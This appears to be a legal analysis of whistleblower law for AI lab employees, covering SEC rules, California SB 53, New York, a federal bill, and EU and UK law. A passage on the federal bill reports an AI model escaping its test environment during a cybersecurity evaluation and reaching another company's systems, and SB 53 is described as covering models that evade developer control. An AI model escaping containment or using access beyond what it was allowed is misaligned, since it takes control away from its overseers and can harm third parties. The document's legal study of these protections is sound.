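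An agreement may violate SEC rules even if it expressly allows employees to report to the SEC. Foot Locker's let departing employees file a charge with the SEC and take part in its investigations, but required them to give up any resulting award. The SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026) treats this as an impediment to reporting because the awards exist to encourage it. Awards are 10 to 30 percent of the money the SEC collects in a case with sanctions above $1 million, so the waiver could cost a whistleblower a great deal. Foot Locker's penalty came to $1,000 for each person who signed.

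The largest penalty the SEC has imposed for impeding whistleblowers is $18 million, against J.P. Morgan. The SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024) describes how the firm asked hundreds of clients to keep their settlements and the underlying facts secret. Those agreements bound customers, so the figure is a poor guide to what a lab would pay over an employment contract. It is also a small amount for a company that investors value at a trillion dollars.

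All these companies settled, so no judge tested the SEC's reading of the rule in their cases. But in 2021 a New York federal court found that Collectors Coffee, an online auction company, had broken the rule, according to the law firm Proskauer. The company and its chief executive had made investors sign agreements that barred them from talking to the SEC, and had then tried to enforce those agreements. The case leaves open whether a judge would punish a company for a clause it never tried to enforce.

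Some lawyers also doubt that Congress gave the SEC the power to write the rule. Allen Matkins' *Still More On Whether The SEC Exceeded Its Authority* cites one New York federal decision rejecting this objection. But in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so a company with enough money to fight the SEC now has a better chance of winning.

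A clause that has never been used can still be punished because of its effect on people who read it. The Government Accountability Office's *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026) draws on interviews with officials at four federal agencies and specialists from six organizations that deal with whistleblowing. Most of the specialists said that even unenforceable NDAs deter reporting, and two pointed to the cost of asking a lawyer what an agreement allows. This is expert opinion from a small, hand-picked group, and it does not show how many reports such agreements have prevented. Of the four agencies, only the SEC took direct action against restrictive agreements.

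### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

GAO counted 32 SEC actions for impeding whistleblowers between the start of the agency's whistleblower program in 2011 and November 2024. A record 11 of them came in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, shortly before the change of administration.

Enforcement then slowed sharply. Paul Atkins became chair in April 2025, and the legal news site Regulatory Oversight's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026) identifies the Foot Locker order of 22 May 2026 as the first action under the rule since then and treats it as a sign of continuity. That reading seems generous, because the order was one small settlement in 13 months, over a clause that Foot Locker had stopped using two years earlier. But the order does show that the SEC under Atkins still accepts that wording alone can break the rule.

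Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents employees, reported that the SEC's staff shrank by 17 percent in fiscal 2025 and that awards to whistleblowers fell from $255 million to just over $60 million. The drop in awards is weaker evidence of a retreat, because one or two very large cases can dominate a year's total. The SEC also expected to owe at least another $218 million in awards for 2025.

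### The 2024 complaint about OpenAI

OpenAI's exit agreements, which had put departing employees' vested equity at risk, reached the SEC within weeks of the right-to-warn letter. On 1 July 2024 Stephen Kohn, a lawyer for one or more anonymous whistleblowers, wrote to the SEC's chair at the time, Gary Gensler, urging him to act on a complaint they had already filed. According to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024), the letter alleged four violations in the company's agreements:

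1. The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
2. Employees needed the company's consent before they disclosed confidential information to federal authorities.
3. Employees had to keep the agreements themselves confidential, although the agreements contained securities violations.
4. Employees had to waive the payments that Congress intended as an incentive to report.

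Kohn compared each of these to earlier SEC cases, citing KBR for the consent requirement and J.P. Morgan for the secrecy of the agreement itself. Under those precedents, OpenAI would have gained little by arguing that it was a private company or had never enforced the terms. Its later changes to the terms would not have been enough either, because KBR had also corrected its wording and still paid a penalty. Kohn asked the SEC to fine OpenAI and to make it tell current and former employees that the terms were void.

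The whistleblowers attached the agreements as exhibits. These were among the safest documents they could have handed over, since an employee is a party to her own contract and usually has a copy. If the wording is the violation, the contract is also proof of it. The evaluator's chat thread is much harder to use because it belongs to the company and is evidence of a securities violation only if someone can also show what the company told investors.

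Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican and longtime advocate of whistleblower laws, obtained the letter and shared it with the press. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* quoted him saying the agreements "must change". On 1 August Grassley (2024) wrote to Sam Altman with three requests, due in two weeks. He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms and how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023. He also asked for records of every employee's request to disclose information to federal authorities, including whether OpenAI had allowed it. If the consent requirement had worked as the whistleblowers alleged, those records would have shown how often it stopped employees from disclosing information.

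OpenAI said publicly that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that the company had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. It did not address the alleged waiver of awards. The policy OpenAI published in January 2026 does address the second allegation, because it lets staff go to outside authorities without telling the company.

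No SEC penalty against OpenAI over these agreements is publicly known. The SEC investigates in private and often closes a case without an announcement, so it could have rejected the complaint, dropped it or kept it open.

### Privileged messages and improper copying

Rule 21F-17 still lets companies enforce agreements that protect information from a lawyer's work for a client. If the manager in the evaluator's thread had asked a company lawyer whether the report had to mention the failed test, that exchange might fall under attorney-client privilege. The test result itself would not be privileged, because telling a fact to a lawyer does not make the fact privileged. The evaluator's own lawyer should separate any privileged exchange from the test result before the evaluator sends anything to the SEC.

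The rule protects communicating with the SEC, but its text does not mention how a person gets the documents she hands over. If the evaluator took a screenshot of a thread she belonged to and gave it only to the SEC, a company that sued her for handing it over would risk breaking the rule. The company would have a better case if it disciplined her for reading a colleague's mailbox or downloading an entire shared drive. Federal whistleblower statutes protect only "lawful" acts from retaliation. Under the SEC's award rules, a whistleblower can lose her claim to an award if a US court finds that she obtained the information by committing a crime. A separate immunity in trade-secret law may protect some confidential disclosures to government, but it also does not address how she got the material.

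One SEC case suggests that a company may not cut off a whistleblower's access to evidence. An employee of NS8, a private fraud-detection company in Las Vegas, believed the company was giving investors inflated customer numbers. He reported this to the SEC and raised it with David Hansen, a co-founder. Hansen then helped remove the employee's access to company systems. In 2022 Hansen settled with the SEC for about $97,000. According to Ballard Spahr, most of the commissioners treated limiting a whistleblower's access to files as an impediment, even after the whistleblower had sent a tip.

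One commissioner, Hester Peirce, dissented because the employee could still talk to the SEC. She had a point, since the rule protects communicating with the SEC and he had already done so. Relying on the Hansen settlement to keep access to company systems after a dismissal would be risky, particularly under a commission that brings so few of these cases. Even on the majority's view, employees who still have access do not gain a right to copy whatever they can open.

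### If the company fires her

A fine for breaking Rule 21F-17 goes to the government, so an employee who has lost her job needs a separate retaliation claim. She may have one under Dodd-Frank, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act or both.

| | Dodd-Frank | Sarbanes-Oxley |
|---|---|---|
| Employers | Private and public | Public companies, many of their subsidiaries, and some contractors |
| Who must have received the report | The SEC, in writing, before the retaliation | A supervisor, an internal investigator, a federal agency or Congress |
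| First step | Lawsuit in federal court | Complaint to the Labor Department |
| Time limit | Usually six years | 180 days |
| Lost pay | Double, with interest | Single, with interest |
| Can a contract force the claim into arbitration? | Yes, according to several appeals courts | No |

The requirement to report to the SEC comes from *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). Paul Somers, a vice president at a real estate company, told senior managers that he suspected securities violations. The company fired him before he had reported them to the SEC. The Supreme Court held unanimously that he was not a whistleblower under Dodd-Frank. The Court also explained that someone who has reported to the SEC is protected if her employer punishes her for raising the same matter at work. She does not have to prove that the SEC report was the reason.

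The order in which the evaluator reports therefore matters. If she goes to her manager first and he fires her that afternoon, she has no Dodd-Frank claim, but she could have one if she had sent the SEC a written report the evening before. Most company policies, and the right-to-warn letter itself, encourage employees to try an internal channel first. An employee of a private lab who follows that advice gives up the only job protection she would have under federal securities law.

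Sarbanes-Oxley protects people who report internally if they reasonably believe they are reporting a type of fraud the act covers or a violation of SEC rules. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court extended this protection to employees of private contractors that work for public companies. The plaintiffs worked for private firms that managed the Fidelity mutual funds, which were public companies with no employees of their own. Lower courts have since tended to limit the ruling to fraud involving the public company or the contractor's work for it. An OpenAI evaluator who complained that OpenAI had misled its own investors would therefore have trouble using *Lawson*, even though OpenAI does business with several public companies, including Microsoft.

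More AI developers are public companies than a year ago. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta have been listed for many years. xAI merged with SpaceX, which went public in June 2026 (Ruwitch, 2026, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*). Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). An Anthropic employee fired in October for reporting investor fraud internally would probably have had no Sarbanes-Oxley claim, while one fired in December for the same reason probably would.

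OpenAI is still private. It filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), but EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that it has since delayed the listing to the first half of 2027. A draft filing probably doesn't bring a company under Sarbanes-Oxley, because the act's coverage depends on having registered securities or a duty to file public reports.

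US appeals courts have held that neither statute's retaliation remedy covers people who work abroad, which would exclude most of Google DeepMind's staff in London. They can still send the SEC a tip and qualify for an award.

### Investors who heard that the model passed

A safety problem becomes a matter for the SEC when a company deceives people who buy or sell its securities about it. The main antifraud regulation, Rule 10b-5, covers shares in both private and listed companies. It forbids false statements and misleading half-truths about material facts, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. To prove fraud, the SEC must also show that the speaker knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was. In February 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the SEC was looking into whether OpenAI, whose shares were not listed on an exchange, had misled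 its investors.

Suppose the evaluator's company is raising money, and on day 12 she sees a slide in which it tells investors that the new model passed all its safety tests. She knows of a chat thread that contradicts this, so she has a reasonable basis to suspect securities fraud, and Rule 21F-17 protects her if she tells the SEC. Through a lawyer, she could anonymously identify the test, the date, the slide and the people in the thread.

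The company could reply that the test was too minor to matter to investors. That would be a good argument if the model had narrowly missed an internal target the company planned to revise anyway, but a poor one if the model had shown it could help plan a cyberattack, because that result could delay the release and the revenue investors were counting on. The evaluator does not have to settle whether the test matters to investors before she reports.

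If she wrote to the SEC on day 13 and the company fired her on day 15 for raising the problem, she could sue under Dodd-Frank at either OpenAI or Anthropic. If she had told only her manager, she would have a Sarbanes-Oxley claim at Anthropic and probably no claim under either statute at OpenAI.

Her tip would not stop the thread from disappearing on day 30. The SEC keeps tips confidential, so the company would not know to expect an investigation, and its duty to preserve the messages might not begin until the agency contacted it. The SEC receives tens of thousands of tips a year and may take months to follow one up. A screenshot would therefore be far more useful to investigators than her description of the thread, but taking one is the step the rule protects least clearly.

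### Investors who heard nothing

Now suppose that the company left the failed test out of its release report and never mentioned safety testing to investors. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an omission violates the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements only if it makes something the company did say misleading. A private company has no general duty to tell investors about its problems, so at a private lab the evaluator would struggle to explain why she suspected a securities violation. Without one, Rule 21F-17 does not apply, and the company could argue that her NDA covered her report.

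A lawyer would first check whether the release report contains a half-truth. If the report claims to list every safety test, or describes the results as complete, omitting a failure makes that claim misleading. Investors may have relied on the report even though the company wrote it for customers and the public. The evaluator would still have to connect the report to the sale of shares, which is easier when the shares are publicly traded.

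At a listed company, she could also compare the thread with the regular filings in which US public companies must describe the main risks to their business. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet over a privacy flaw in its Google+ social network. The company had warned in general terms that such flaws might occur, then reported no material change to its risks after its executives learned of one. If a lab warns in a filing that its models "could" fail safety tests when one already has, the evaluator could make a similar argument. The argument would depend on how serious the failure was and who knew about it.

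A company selling shares to the public for the first time must also file a registration statement. It can be liable for leaving out a required material fact, even if nothing in the statement is misleading. Anthropic's filing can already be challenged on this ground, and OpenAI's could be too if its listing goes ahead.

If none of this applies, the evaluator could take a misleading release report to the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer deception and accepts confidential and anonymous complaints. But GAO found that the commission cannot protect complainants from retaliation, and that the Labor Department cannot take up their retaliation complaints.

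## Which whistleblower laws cover AI safety concerns, and do they cover documents?

If the evaluator's company told investors nothing about safety testing, she will probably have to rely on state whistleblower law instead of securities law. California and New York protect some reports about dangerous AI, and proposals in Congress would protect more. None of these laws or proposals goes beyond protecting reporting to give her an express right to copy or keep the documents that support her report. European Union law comes close to giving her that right, but British law does not.

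### California Labor Code section 1102.5

California's general whistleblower statute covers employees in every industry. Justia's *2021 California Code* (2021) bars employers from retaliating against an employee for reporting what she has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of federal, state or local law. She may report to a government agency, to anyone with authority over her, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Lawmakers amended the statute effective January 2024, but the current text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5* (2026) has the same wording on recipients.

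The protection applies "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties", which matters to an evaluator because reporting failed tests is her job. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, warn that without such wording an employer may argue that a safety tester was only doing her job and so was not a whistleblower. The statute also protects an employee who refuses to take part in a violation. If the law required the company to publish the failed test, the evaluator could refuse to edit it out.

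An employer also may not punish an employee because it believes she "may disclose" a violation. If the company learned that the evaluator had photographed the thread, and fired her because it feared she would take the photo to the state attorney general, she could have a claim even if she had not reported anything. The company would say it fired her for taking the photo, and a jury would have to decide the real reason. If she had already made a report, the timing could help her. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, describe a California rule that presumes retaliation when an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of protected activity, unless the employer can rebut it.

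The statute doesn't cover how an employee may obtain or keep evidence, but its trade secret exception lets employers enforce confidentiality rules that protect trade secrets and act against employees who break them. *Labor Code 1102.5 California*, a law firm's guide, still lists trade secrets among the statute's limits. A photo of the thread is therefore riskier if it shows someone explaining how the company trained the model than if it only shows the manager agreeing to drop the test.

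Section 1102.5 does not cover many AI workers and many AI dangers. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research institute LawAI, notes that the section excludes contractors, whom frontier labs often hire to test models, and dangers that break no law.

### What SB 53 added

SB 53, the frontier AI law in force since 1 January 2026, lets employees report more of those dangers, mainly because it created duties that AI companies can break. It applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places heavier duties on large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. In January 2026 LawAI listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one, but that list is probably out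 of date.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

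If the failed test was part of one of those assessments, a large developer that leaves it out has probably broken the law. The evaluator could report the omission under section 1102.5, and so could a colleague in accounting who read the thread. This partly answers the right-to-warn letter's complaint that whistleblower law focuses on illegal conduct while AI risks are mostly unregulated. The thread would also be strong evidence, since a manager who agreed to hide a result would struggle to claim good faith.

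The test has to concern a catastrophic risk, and the definition is narrow. The company must be able to foresee that its model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this in one of these ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
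- by carrying out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user

A test showing that the model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent would fit the definition. A test showing that it could help a human hacker shut down a hospital network probably would not, because a person would be directing the attack. LawAI says the same of any crime a human tells the model to commit, however large. Bullock and Arnold's example of a lab that misrepresents its model's ability to plan cyberattacks could therefore fall outside the definition. If the lab's published framework covered that kind of hacking, an employee could try arguing that the lab had broken the framework, which would itself violate SB 53.

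LawAI also objects that nobody can calculate the harm from a new technology precisely enough to know whether it exceeds the threshold, and that the law as written treats a risk of 49 deaths as too small to report. Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student who compared SB 53 with the main federal bill, gives the example of chatbots that contribute to users' psychotic episodes. These chatbots are clearly a danger to public health but probably not a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

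### Who can report a danger that breaks no law

SB 53 lets some employees report a catastrophic danger even if the company has complied with every rule. It covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", such as a death or injury caused by loss of control over a model. The danger must be specific and substantial, and the employee must have reasonable cause to believe it exists.

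It is uncertain how many people this covers. LawAI suggests that a broad reading could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, because the theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident. A narrow reading might include only the safety team members who handle catastrophic risks. An evaluator who tests for dangerous behavior has a good case on either reading if her tests cover those risks. Companies must tell covered employees about their rights, either with a workplace notice or in writing once a year. A written notice that an evaluator received and acknowledged would help her show that the company considered her covered.

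Earlier drafts of California's AI safety law protected more whistleblowers. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* praised one that covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that the final text leaves out many job roles and circumstances. According to a California State Assembly analysis, trade groups including TechNet opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it, but that position applied to the whole bill and doesn't show that they asked for narrower whistleblower protections.

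A covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. LawAI cautions that "federal authority" is undefined and may not include members of Congress. The press is not among these recipients, even when the danger is urgent.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. The company must send the person who reported monthly updates, and every quarter it must share reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. An employee can use this channel if she believes in good faith that there is a problem, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause. LawAI points out that someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly and still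 have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished her. The law does not expressly forbid the company from trying to identify people who report anonymously.

### Silencing contracts and missing documents

SB 53 bars a frontier developer from making or enforcing a contract that prevents a covered employee from making these reports. This closes a possible loophole, because section 1102.5 forbids any "rule, regulation, or policy" that stops employees from reporting but does not mention contracts. LawAI had warned that similar wording in an early draft of SB 53 might not cover an agreement signed by one person. The ban also applies to contracts that stop a covered employee from reporting ordinary lawbreaking under section 1102.5. Like the SEC's Rule 21F-17, it makes the restriction itself unlawful, so a covered evaluator does not have to wait for the company to sue her.

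The ban applies to contracts that prevent disclosure, and a clause against copying does not obviously do that. The company could say that the evaluator was always free to describe the thread to the attorney general. She could answer that a description without proof has little value as a disclosure when the proof will disappear in 30 days. Her argument is reasonable, but SB 53 does not support it with any language about obtaining or keeping documents.

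SB 53's only rule on preserving records applies to the company. A developer that redacts part of a document it has to publish, for example to protect a trade secret, must keep the unredacted information for five years. It must also describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can. A company that leaves out a failed test without saying so, rather than redacting it, has no matching duty to keep the result. The rule would not preserve chat threads about the test in either case.

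If the company retaliates, a covered employee can ask a court for a temporary order to stop it. She needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and the judge must consider whether the retaliation would deter her colleagues from speaking up. The order cannot stop the company from disciplining her for conduct unrelated to her claim, and the company would probably argue that copying documents is unrelated. The burden of proof for winning the case is the same as under section 1102.5, so her report need only have been a contributing factor in the punishment.

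SB 53's penalties for retaliation are weak. According to LawAI, the state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, while other violations of the law can cost up to $1 million each. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the law for not providing compensatory and punitive damages or a clear deadline for suing. Employees' reports are exempt from public-records requests, so it will take time to learn whether anyone uses these protections. The attorney general must begin publishing anonymized annual summaries in 2027.

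### New York

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, will take effect on 1 January 2027 without whistleblower protection. The list of sections in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) includes nothing on employees. Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* describes an earlier version that would have banned retaliation against employees who disclosed AI risks, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation for each employee. Accounts differ on when that section was removed. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) attributes the removal to the amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* places it in an earlier round of changes to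 the bill.

The loss matters less because New York's general whistleblower statute, section 740 of the Labor Law, is broader than California's. The New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740* reproduces the statute. It covers current and former employees and most individual contractors, who may report a violation of law or anything they reasonably believe poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It sets no minimum number of deaths and does not limit the kind of danger. Once the RAISE Act takes effect, workers in New York will also be able to report breaches of it under section 740.

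A worker may report to a supervisor or to a public body, which includes Congress, courts, regulators and police. Before going to a public body, she must normally make a good-faith effort to tell her employer and give it a reasonable time to fix the problem. The statute makes an exception if she reasonably believes that telling a supervisor would lead to the destruction of evidence or other concealment.

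Automatic deletion alone might not satisfy that exception, because the thread would disappear on day 30 whether or not she told anyone. She would have a better argument if she feared that her complaint would lead her manager to delete it sooner. If she worked in New York, she could also use an exception for cases where the supervisor already knows about the problem and will not correct it, such as when a manager has agreed to hide a failed test.

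Section 740 lets her go to a regulator while the thread still exists, which could help investigators ask for it in time. But it has no provision on whether she may copy the thread herself. A judge may also order her to pay the employer's legal costs if her case under the section had no basis in law or fact.

### The federal proposals

No general federal whistleblower law protects most private-sector workers in the United States. The main proposal for AI workers is the Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792), which Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of any employer, not only frontier labs. It would cover reports to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress, a manager, or a colleague with power to act.

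The bill covers security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, AI-related violations of federal law, and cases where a company fails to "appropriately respond" when AI poses a "substantial and specific danger" to national security or to the public's health or safety. Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the need for the danger standard with an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned the government. SB 53 would have protected her only if she had reasonable cause to expect more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

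Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond". They say that no other federal whistleblower law has such a requirement, and that courts have interpreted "substantial and specific danger" for decades under the law that protects federal employees. In their view, the wording would force a whistleblower to show both that the danger existed and that the company responded inadequately. A company could then point to almost any response, however superficial, and argue that she had no protection.

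They somewhat overstate the burden, because the bill protects a person who reasonably believes that the company failed to respond, even if she is wrong. But she would still need grounds for that belief, and the evidence may be in meetings and messages she cannot see. If an evaluator raised the danger on the day she discovered it, the company could say it had not yet had time to respond. There is a fair case for giving a company a chance to fix a danger before an employee goes to the government, but the bill applies the same condition to an employee who only tells her manager.

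S.1792 protects a "lawful act" done in providing information, but it has no provision on obtaining or keeping documents. An employee who broke into a restricted database would probably lose protection for that act. The bill does not specify whether a breach of contract also makes an act unlawful. An employee who copied documents in breach of an NDA could argue that the company cannot use the NDA to narrow what counts as lawful, because another clause prevents any agreement from waiving or altering her rights. The company would reply that she never had a right to copy the documents.

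Critics have proposed many other changes:

- Gitau and colleagues would cover violations of state AI laws, so that an employee who reported a breach of SB 53 would have federal protection too. They would also protect outside evaluators who test a model under an access agreement but receive no pay from the lab.
- They would fine companies up to 1 percent of worldwide revenue for each act of retaliation, count lost equity as back pay, and stop employers from using a worker's visa against her.
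- Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, would protect reports that a company had ignored its own safety procedures. SB 53 already makes that a legal violation for large developers if they fail to follow their published frameworks.

Gitau and colleagues would also protect some disclosures to the public, for instance when official channels have failed. Ganz and Koch, who also co-wrote that proposal, advise against this in their own guide from the same month because it would be unprecedented in the United States. None of these proposals would shield an employee from liability for acquiring documents. Ganz and Koch come closest. They recommend immunity from civil and criminal liability "with respect to protected disclosures", but this would not clearly cover copying documents before a disclosure.

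Employers' main objection is still the risk to trade secrets. LawAI accepts in its guide to drafting these laws that if a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's model weights by hiring an employee who had access to them. It suggests that lawmakers could address such concerns by protecting only reports to a designated government office that can handle the information securely. S.1792 avoids the worst of these problems because it does not protect disclosures to the press or competitors. But it protects reports to any member of Congress, whose office may be less secure than a specialized agency.

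In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act also has whistleblower provisions. Sayidali and colleagues consider S.1792 the strongest of the proposals, none of which had become law when they wrote on 20 August 2026. Congress usually passes the defense bill in December, so employees can check then whether the final version includes the amendment. S.1792 will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

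Congress could also weaken the protection that California employees already have. Cooley reported in March 2026 that the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws. If a federal law displaced SB 53's duties on testing and truthful statements but left section 1102.5 alone, employees could still report violations of law, but far fewer safety concerns would qualify as violations.

### The European Union

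The EU's whistleblower law, Directive 2019/1937, directly addresses how an employee obtained her evidence. It sets minimum standards that each member state must write into national law. It protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors, volunteers, job applicants and former employees. To be protected, they need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns a breach of the EU laws the directive covers.

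Article 21 protects a person who reports under the directive from liability for acquiring or accessing the information she reports, unless doing so was a crime in itself. According to the directive's preamble, an employee may copy documents she can lawfully access, or take them off the premises, even if her contract makes them the company's property. The immunity can also cover reading a colleague's email or opening files outside her normal work, as long as this raises only civil or employment liability. National criminal law still applies to hacking and physical trespass. The preamble guides courts but does not bind them, and some member states may treat reading a colleague's email as a crime.

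Suppose an evaluator in the Dublin office of a US lab photographed a thread she belonged to and sent the photo to the authorities. If the thread revealed a covered breach, Article 21 should protect her from a claim for taking the photo. It would not protect her if she kept the photo for years and reported nothing, because the immunity covers only information that a person later reports or lawfully makes public. If she copied a whole shared drive to prove one omission, the company could still pursue her for the files she had no reason to report.

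Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. That act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Hiding a failed test from EU regulators could therefore be a breach, but it is less clear that omitting it from a voluntary public report would be. The directive does not protect a report merely because it describes a danger.

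The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees those models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. It lets people report suspected breaches anonymously in any official EU language and then exchange messages with the office. Ganz and Koch note that under the directive, authorities should acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The evaluator in California could use the tool too, but EU law would do little to help her if her employer sued her in a California court over the photo.

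### Google DeepMind's London staff

The UK left the EU before the deadline for adopting the directive, so Article 21 does not protect Google DeepMind's employees in London. They rely on the Employment Rights Act 1996, which covers employees and many other workers. A worker must reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal duty, a danger to someone's health or safety, or the deliberate concealment of any of these. Unlike SB 53, the act sets no minimum number of victims, and the danger need not involve lawbreaking.

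In the UK, workers may report to their employer, a legal adviser or a regulator on an official list. They may go to others, including the press, only under stricter conditions. For example, a worker may do so if no listed regulator covers the problem and she reasonably believes her employer would conceal or destroy the evidence if she told it first. She must also act reasonably and not for personal gain. This route may matter for AI because the UK has no general AI regulator.

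The act voids gagging clauses, so an NDA cannot stop a DeepMind researcher from making a protected disclosure. But the NDA's other terms still apply, including a ban on copying company material.

The Court of Appeal made a similar distinction in *Bolton School v Evans* (2006). Evans, a technology teacher, had warned that his school's new computer system was not secure enough to protect personal data. To prove it, he broke into the system and disabled some accounts, then told the school what he had done. The school gave him a warning. He resigned and brought a whistleblowing claim. He lost because the law protected his disclosure but not his conduct in gathering proof, and the court accepted that the school had disciplined him for breaking in.

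Photographing a thread one can already read is much less serious than breaking into a computer system, and if a company fired an employee for it, an employment tribunal might suspect that the real reason was her report. But if the company convinced the tribunal that the photo was the real reason, *Evans* would support the dismissal. The EU directive might not have protected Evans himself either, since hacking is usually a crime. British and EU law differ more when an employee breaks only her contract or a company policy to obtain evidence.

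| Law | Who it protects | What they may report | To whom | Obtaining or keeping documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees | Violations of law | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate | No provision; has a trade-secret exception |
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Catastrophic dangers, violations of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, covered colleagues who can investigate | No provision |
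| New York Labor Law 740 | Employees, former employees, most individual contractors | Violations of law, substantial and specific dangers | Supervisors; public bodies, usually after telling the employer | No provision; no need to tell the employer first if evidence would be destroyed |
| S.1792 (a bill, not law as of August 2026) | Employees and contractors, current and former | Federal violations, security lapses, failures to respond to danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, colleagues who can act | No provision; protects only lawful acts |
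| EU Directive 2019/1937 | People who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of covered EU law, including the AI Act | Employer, authorities, the public in limited cases | No liability for acquiring what they report, unless the acquisition was a crime |
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Employees and many other workers | Crimes, breaches of legal duty, dangers, concealment | Employer, legal advisers, listed regulators, others under stricter conditions | Does not protect conduct used to gather proof |

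## How far does trade-secret law protect an employee who holds internal documents?

No American whistleblower statute expressly gives the evaluator a right to keep documents, so if she copies one, her company may sue her for misusing its trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets companies bring such claims in federal court, but it also gives immunity to people who pass a secret to a lawyer or a government official to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity clearly covers handing over a document, but it is less clear whether it covers taking and holding the document first, which an employee has to do if her evidence will disappear in 30 days.

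### What counts as a trade secret

*Title 18* of the U.S. Code defines almost any business, scientific or technical information, in any form, as a trade secret if it meets two conditions. Its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because other people who could profit from it do not know it and could not readily find it out by proper means.

The weights of an unreleased model easily meet this test because they are expensive to produce, labs guard them closely, and a rival that obtained them could run the model at once. Weights that a company has published for anyone to download are not secret. Training details usually qualify until someone publishes them. Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI* reports that xAI listed the full source code and architecture of its Grok model among its trade secrets.

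Evaluation results are harder to classify. A long report may describe test methods that took months to develop, or show a rival which kinds of safety training did not work. The bare fact that a model failed a test is less likely to qualify as a trade secret. Disclosing it might embarrass the company, but avoiding embarrassment is not the kind of value the definition requires. WilmerHale's *Readily Ascertainable* (2025) describes a federal appeals court ruling that a spreadsheet of passwords to a company's systems was not a trade secret, although any company would want to keep such a list from outsiders.

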